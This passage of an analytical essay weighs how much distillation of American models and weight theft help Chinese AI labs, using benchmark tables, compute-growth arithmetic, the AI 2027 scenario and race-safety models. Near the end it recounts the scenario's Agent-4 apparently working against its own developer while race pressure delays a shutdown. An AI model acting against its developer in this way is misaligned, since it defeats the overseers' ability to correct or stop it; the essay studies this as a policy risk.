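The accusers give much more detail about how much the companies copied than about what they gained. CNAS argues that the extracted tokens would be valuable because even a third of them would exceed the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 "by orders of magnitude." Epoch AI estimates that data at 6.4 billion tokens. Split equally, Lambert's total of 150 to 400 billion tokens would give each company 8 to 21 times that amount. But the shares were unequal, and DeepSeek's was smaller than R1's fine-tuning data. Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's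 next model.

Some of the dates in the agencies' allegation are also inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of them came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have helped only with later versions. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the alleged distillation period.

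The case of Kimi K3 has a similar problem. Moonshot described K3 as competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). A week later, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The September advisory repeats this claim. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and had to withdraw it from 12 June to 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had less than three weeks of public access to Fable before releasing K3.

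That is long enough to add some of Fable's answers near the end of training, but not to build a model of 2.8 trillion weights around them. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable probably had no effect on K3. K3's developers had much more time to use answers from older Claude and GPT models, which the agencies also list.

Even complete records of the copying would not show how much it improved a model. CNAS points out that measuring this directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also ambiguous. Chinese models do better on science and coding than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that they learned those skills from American models or that their developers focused on the most profitable skills.

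### How much a student gains

The best public measurements come from DeepSeek's own models. In January 2025 DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics contest; MATH, a collection of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

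| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion weights in total. The largest student is about a twentieth of that size, yet its AIME score was 91% of R1's. The smallest student did far worse. It scored only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would score 25% because each question has four possible answers. But it scored 83.9% on MATH, so anyone who looked only at that test would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability it had picked up.

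Epoch AI estimates that distillation let the student models reach their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than they would otherwise have needed, and their MATH scores with at least 100 times less. Epoch AI distrusts both figures as a guide to general ability because they differ so much and come from narrow tests.

It therefore looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an American open-weight model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models may be several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

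Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not by enough to make up for the tenfold gap. If the leader's effective compute grows 15x a year, as in the earlier calculation, a threefold saving equals ln 3 / ln 15 = 0.41 years of growth, or about five months. A fivefold saving equals about seven months.

These figures may be too high for a Chinese company copying an American model. DeepSeek could train its students on R1's complete reasoning, which American developers usually hide. The students were also much smaller than a flagship model, and Alibaba had already pre-trained them. Their good scores after four billion tokens show only that a small amount of training can add new skills to an already capable model.

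Adding a teacher's answers to the training data can make a student model worse. Lambert says the newest data may clash with the rest, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers building open models have had trouble switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes got the best results from a smaller one.

### Why students still need their own training

Distillation mostly gives a rival a starting point. To reach the frontier, the student model also needs reinforcement learning, in which it tries many problems and the rival reinforces whatever worked. The student has to learn largely from its own attempts, because another model's attempts do not show which mistakes the student tends to make. Generating the student's attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and the rival cannot get them from the teacher model.

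In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that this produces the largest gains. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills other models, and thinks developers mainly struggle to build varied tasks and reliable ways of checking the answers. A teacher's answers help the student solve its first few problems, but they aren't essential. When DeepSeek developed R1, it also trained a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. That version worked, though it was less efficient to train and somewhat odd.

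Lambert agrees that distillation is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning. It is still useful when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where its own model cannot yet solve enough problems to learn from. CNAS sees this as a reason to take distillation seriously, because a student model that starts out stronger can learn from harder problems, and its successes can then improve the next model's training data.

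Both may be right, because a better start speeds up all the work that follows, but a developer that cannot afford the later training will gain little from it. Anthropic itself argues that companies need advanced chips to distill models on a large scale.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. CNAS argues that several competitive, technically skilled companies would not put so much effort into it unless it helped. China also has fewer firms that sell expert-written answers and training tasks, so its developers may depend on American models for this material. CNAS quotes a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts.

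These are good reasons to think that distillation helps, but not that it explains most of China's progress. At $15 per million tokens, the public price of K3's output, even the high estimate for MiniMax would come to only about $5 million. A company might pay that much just to save a few weeks.

Beren compares distillation to American companies paying human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts it could pay, but copying a model is faster and cheaper. If that is right, Chinese developers use American models' answers because they are convenient, and losing them would slow progress and raise costs but not stop progress.

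Others give Chinese researchers more credit. Elly Rostoum argues in a piece for CEPA that, whatever part distillation played, two successful frontier labs show that Chinese researchers are talented. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want sanctions on the companies involved but accept that Chinese developers also make real advances of their own. They worry that distillation could make American officials overestimate what China can do independently.

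The measured lag was about the same at the end of 2026 as its average from 2023 through 2025, which is rough evidence that distillation isn't powerful enough to close the gap. If it were, two years of it on an industrial scale should have reduced the lag noticeably. Distillation might still have kept Chinese companies from falling further behind by offsetting other problems, such as the growing shortage of chips.

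A better test began in the autumn of 2026, when American companies became better at blocking distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its flagship GLM-5.5, partly because of these defenses, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company then hoped to release the model by the end of the year, which would have meant a delay of a month or two.

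A new American rule limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its computing power abroad. So far, losing access to chips looks more harmful than losing access to answers. But this evidence comes from a few unnamed people, and Z.ai could still train on the answers it had already collected.

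Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion weights. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai would have made a substantial advance of its own.

The evidence suggests that distillation saves Chinese developers one to seven months. It is probably an important part of how they train models, as the American agencies claim, but not necessarily the main reason the models are good. Most of the work is still pre-training, reinforcement learning and engineering.

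### What distillation implies about stolen weights

Stolen weights would give a rival more than the model's answers do. The rival would get every skill the model has, including those it never thought to ask about, and could use the model as soon as it was running. It could also distill the stolen model, and the owner could not hide anything from it.

But a rival that already distills has less to gain from theft. Suppose distillation saves China five months, leaving it eight months behind released models instead of 13. If China stole the newest released weights every six months and needed two months to get them running, it would be five months behind on average, whether or not it also distilled. Theft would then save it three months, compared with eight without distillation. If distillation saves only two months, China would be 10 months behind without it, and theft would save three months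 instead of five.

The history of distillation also supports part of the case that theft would help a rival catch up. Chinese companies with good engineers quickly put copied material to use and kept copying newer models. A government that stole weights could probably rely on the same skills. But even companies with hundreds of billions of copied tokens trailed the models they copied by months, because they had to train a new model each time while the original developers went on to build newer ones.

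### When developers withhold their best models

A model distilled from another can surpass it with enough training of its own, so US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went too far when he said in September that China can "never get ahead" because it distills American models. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from Opus. But withholding a model limits distillation much more than it limits theft.

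Suppose a developer holds each new model back for three months before release, and a rival then needs four months to train a student model on the released model's answers. A student that exactly matched its teacher would start out seven months behind the developer's best private model. If the developer held models back for a year, the student would start out 16 months behind. A rival whose own work left it 13 months behind released models under the three-month delay would also be 16 months behind the best private model, so distillation under the one-year delay would no longer help it. Stealing the private weights would still bring it within months of that model.

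Developers rarely hold models back for that long, because they need the revenue and customers can go to a competitor. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling access to its models. Hiding a model's reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts cost less than withholding a model, and the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that these measures can work.

Without access to the newest American models, Chinese developers could still distill each other's models or use strong open-weight models, which anyone can run and whose full reasoning is visible. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing the American models would be a temporary setback for some labs. The loss would hurt independent companies most, because big technology companies have data from their own products to train on.

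## Whether theft can keep rivals level as AI speeds up research

A rival that steals a frontier model can also use it for AI research, because today's best models write code, run experiments and suggest improvements to their successors. The argument that theft closes the gap assumes that the rival can build on the stolen model or replace it with a newer one, and that the leader doesn't pull away in the meantime. Both assumptions depend increasingly on how much research each side's AI can do, and the leader has far more computing power for that research.

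### How better models speed up research

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write the code, test it on a small scale and interpret the results. AI can do part of each step. A better model makes this work faster, so the developer builds the next model sooner, and that model speeds up the work again. When AI does nearly all of this research, people call the process recursive self-improvement.

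Two things hold the process back. Experiments need computing power however fast the AI writes code, and researchers usually find the easiest improvements first.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must help researchers in order to double a company's overall rate of progress. If the company's computing power grows no faster than before, its methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

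pace of research = √labor × √experiment compute.

If experiment compute stays the same, doubling or tripling the pace of research takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times.

The same formula can be used to estimate how fast a rival could do research with a stolen AI researcher. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute can run a tenth as many copies of the model and a tenth as many experiments. Its research would go at √(1/10) × √(1/10), or one tenth, of the leader's pace. This estimate is probably too low, because some of the leader's many copies will duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

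### Two sides with the same model

Suppose a rival steals the leader's newest weights and all its methods and starts using them immediately, but has only a tenth of the leader's compute for research. With AI's help, the leader makes as much progress in a year as it would have made in three years without AI.

If we also assume that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast, so the rival makes 0.95 years' worth of progress in a year. That is about as fast as the leader would go without AI, but too slow to keep up. After 12 months, the rival is where the leader was after 3.8 months, so it is 8.2 months behind.

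More generally, if the pace grows with compute raised to the power *a*, the rival's lag after *t* months is *t*(1 − 10⁻ᵃ). The table shows this lag for different values of *a*.

| Value of *a* | Rival's pace compared with the leader's | Lag after 6 months | Lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cotra's formula) | 10% | 5.4 months | 10.8 months |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4.1 months | 8.2 months |
| 0.25 | 56% | 2.6 months | 5.3 months |
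| Rival does no research | 0% | 6 months | 12 months |

The gap starts to reopen on the first day in every case. Suppose the rival was eight months behind before the theft and needs two months to get the stolen model running. If it does no research with the model, it will be eight months behind again after six months of use. If it uses the model for research and *a* = 0.5, this takes almost nine months, which extends the theft's benefit by about three months. Under Cotra's formula, the research adds only about three weeks.

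Stronger feedback does not change the rival's lag in months, but it increases the amount of progress the leader makes in that time. Suppose each side's pace doubles with every four years' worth of ordinary progress it makes. The rival still takes 3.2 times as long as the leader to make the same progress, so after a year it is still 8.2 months behind. But the leader is now ahead by 3.2 years' worth of ordinary research instead of two. If methods improve 3x in an ordinary year, the leader's methods are more than 30 times as efficient as the rival's, instead of about ten times.

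The example overstates how much theft helps the rival because it leaves out the leader's advantage in training compute. Once the leader trains a successor with ten times as much compute as the rival can afford, the rival will fall further behind even if its methods are just as good.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a theft is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the story on trends, expert feedback and about 25 tabletop exercises, and warned that everything after 2026 was much less certain.

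In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. Chinese leaders consider stealing OpenBrain's current model, Agent-1. They expect only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and improve its security, so they wait for a better model. In February 2027 they steal the weights of Agent-2.

| Date in the scenario | Event | Speed of OpenBrain's research on methods, compared with no AI help |
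|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1 for research | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain is training Agent-2 | 3x |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | 3x |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain develops Agent-3 | 4x |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute much | 10x |
| August 2027 | DeepCent, still improving Agent-2, reaches 10x | 25x |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain develops Agent-4 | 50x |

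By August DeepCent is two months behind, so the theft and continued spying have cut its lag by four months. This is within the three to six months that the earlier calculation gave for regular thefts of weights. But OpenBrain now makes far more progress in two months. If its research speed rises steadily from 10x to 25x between June and August, it makes about three years' worth of ordinary progress in methods in that time.

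Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. Its spies do get research secrets, but these are of little use because Russia has no major AI project of its own.

### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that China pools its compute. In the scenario, China has 10% of the world's compute in August 2027, and almost all of it works for DeepCent. American companies have 70%, but they compete with each other, and OpenBrain has only 20%. DeepCent therefore has half as much compute as its main rival, rather than a seventh, and works at half OpenBrain's pace. At that pace, a rival that drew level in February would be three months behind by August. In the scenario DeepCent is two months behind, and the stolen secrets could account for the difference.

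If DeepCent had a tenth of OpenBrain's compute instead of half, the first row of the earlier table would apply, and it would be more than five months behind by August.

Pooling compute could help China as much in reality as in the scenario, since the whole country had only slightly more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI was using. But Chinese companies still compete with each other, and about a third of the country's compute goes to other work. The estimates used earlier put China's share of the world's AI compute at about 7% at the end of 2026, less than in the scenario.

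A thief with only one chance gains more by waiting for a stronger model, but the leader may improve its security in the meantime. Agent-1 would have raised China's research speed by nearly 50%, whereas Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research.

The scenario also depends on China being unable to steal another model. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects OpenBrain to reach level 4 on RAND's scale soon after the theft and level 5 about a year after a government-backed effort begins. RAND researchers and their co-authors later estimated that level 5 would take at least five years. Dean's faster estimate assumes that superhuman AI helps with the work and that the government makes it a top priority. If security improves more slowly, China could steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, and the gap might close again.

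### How much AI is speeding up research now

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and that AI caused most of the current speedup.

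The estimate is uncertain. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3x to 3x. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

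Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." The company evidently thinks that even measurements of its progress would help a rival.

The speedup also has a simpler possible explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training later, in which case its pace need not keep rising. The public evidence does not rule this out, though METR's redacted evidence might.

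The change is even sharper in OpenAI's pretraining data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that log-perplexity, the measure of prediction error they used for their sevenfold figure, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

But the old rate may have been unusually slow. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then got the benefit of two years of ordinary human research all at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training, which the measure leaves out. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the shape of the curve is due to measurement error, though he doubts it.

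Companies have begun to share such data anyway, so they can agree on limits to the pace of AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Anthropic published its own curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

The evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up research, but not that the speedup is sevenfold or will keep growing.

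METR's assessment led the *AI 2027* team to change its forecasts again. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

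Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated in November from METR's figures that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7x, which put the company five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, Anthropic already has models about as useful for research as the one China steals in the scenario.

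### Why a stolen model ages sooner

Suppose a stolen model remains useful for competing with the leader until the leader's effective compute has quadrupled. If effective compute grows 15x a year, the model stays useful for about six months. If progress doubles in speed, that falls to three months. *AI 2027* depicts overall progress at five times the old speed by June 2027, which would reduce it to about five weeks, so a thief that needed two months to get the model running would be too late.

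A thief could shorten the delay between stealing a model and using it by having AI adapt the model to the thief's chips. It would also have to steal more often, because the same lag in months would leave it further behind in capability as progress sped up. If progress doubled in speed, the thief would have to halve both the delay and the time between thefts to stay equally close.

For the same reason, the gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Chinese models were about as many months behind at the end of 2026 as they had been on average from 2023 to 2025. If the leaders were improving twice as fast by then, the gap in capability was about twice as large.

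Faster progress also makes a well-timed theft more valuable. A government might need a stolen model for only a few weeks to find flaws in an enemy's computer systems. A rival that expects AI to take over research within months has more reason to steal a model just before that happens than to plan for years of regular thefts.

### How the leader can respond

A leader can keep its best models to itself, as OpenBrain does in the scenario when it uses Agent-2 for research instead of releasing it. This prevents rivals from distilling the model, but Chinese spies already work inside the company and know what the model can do. The revenue lost by withholding a model matters less to a company that would rather use its chips for research than for customers.

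If spies steal a model, the leader can respond by improving security. After the theft in *AI 2027*, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. AI also reduces the number of people who need to know the company's secrets. Dean expects about 2,000 employees to have broad access to recent methods in 2026, falling to 200 and then to about 100 during 2027 as AI takes over their work. If 1% of them were leaking secrets to China, the number of leakers would fall from 20 to 2 and then to 1.

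Even one spy can be enough to leak research methods. In the scenario, the last spy passes on methods, including plans for Agent-4, until August 2027. Dean therefore expects methods to remain harder to protect than weights.

The leader's government can also pool its companies' compute, as China does. American officials in the scenario consider taking data centers from weaker companies and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. DeepCent would then have a fifth of OpenBrain's compute instead of half. With *a* = 0.5, DeepCent's pace would fall from 71% of OpenBrain's to 45%, and its lag would grow almost twice as fast. Pooling compute would probably do more to restore the lead than new security measures, which cannot take back a stolen model. But it would concentrate a lot of power in one company.

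The leader would gain less by stealing back, because a follower has fewer secrets worth taking. Dean assumes the United States has sources inside China's project until May 2027. They could warn the leader if DeepCent found something new. If each side could steal all of the other's methods, neither would gain a lasting advantage in knowledge from research, and the side with more compute would still be ahead.

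Retaliation carries more risk. In *AI 2027* the US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has disconnected its main data center from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan. Some Chinese officials later urge action against the island, which makes most of America's AI chips.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic expects compute to decide whether the United States keeps its lead. In the first of two scenarios it published in May 2026, the American government tightens chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second, the government does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

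Anthropic argues that the lead grows through the feedback described above, in which "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage." More compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods and models, and these help with the next round of research.

The company would benefit from the policies it recommends. The Decoder's news report on the paper, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, calls the paper's timing "no coincidence." Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, which also have commercial interests, signed the July letter warning policymakers not to treat distillation as unlawful misappropriation.

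The measured lag only weakly supports Anthropic's forecast. The United States had far more compute than China from 2023 to 2026, yet its lead in months did not clearly grow. Anthropic could reply that AI has only recently begun to do much of the research, and that smuggled chips and distillation kept the lead from growing. If so, the lead should grow noticeably in 2027, particularly if the new limits on distillation and foreign data centers work.

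Anthropic's three recommendations cover chips, distillation and exports of American AI. None covers protecting weights from spies, although theft would be much more valuable in the first scenario. A rival 12 to 24 months behind that needed two months to get a stolen model running would gain 10 to 22 months. China's rulers would have more reason to attempt theft than they do with a lag of eight months.

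### Whether a narrower gap is safer

Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. A well-known model of such races supports this. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

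Suppose there are two teams. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and *e* the enmity between them. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, the other team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the rival can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning in this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. If each team knows the other's capability, the leader therefore chooses

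*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If theft cuts the lead to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The danger also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, so spying could make a race more dangerous even if the spies never stole anything their own side could use.

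In this model, however, a rival that is far behind either loses harmlessly or never races seriously. In reality, it might take a desperate gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, studied races between states and found conditions in which a closer race lowers the risk.

A close race can be safer than a large lead if the trailing rival would skip safety tests to win. Suppose a leader that is far ahead works carefully and has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. Its rival can win only by skipping safety tests, which gives it a 30% chance of winning and a 50% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. The total risk is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50%, or 18.5%. If the two were close and each took moderate precautions, with a 15% chance of disaster whoever won, the close race would be safer. But if the distant rival had only a 10% chance of winning,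 the total risk would be 9.5%, and the large lead would be safer.

Theft may combine the dangers of both kinds of race. It suddenly narrows the gap, which puts pressure on the leader, but it doesn't give the rival more compute. The rival can therefore expect to fall behind again, which gives it a reason to take risks while it is still close. If the rival had narrowed the gap by getting more chips, it would at least not face the same deadline.

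*AI 2027* gives an example of the pressure a close rival puts on the leading company. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and ask management to stop using the model. Management hesitates because DeepCent is only two months behind. With an eight-month lead, OpenBrain could have investigated for five months and still been ahead.

A narrower gap might still make an agreement easier to reach. In the scenario, China wants an arms control treaty because it fears losing, but American officials prefer to try to increase their lead. A leading country that no longer expected to extend its lead might be more willing to negotiate. Anthropic argues the opposite, that talks on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. A treaty would also require each side to trust the other's promises or verify that it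 was keeping them, and a recent theft would make trust harder.
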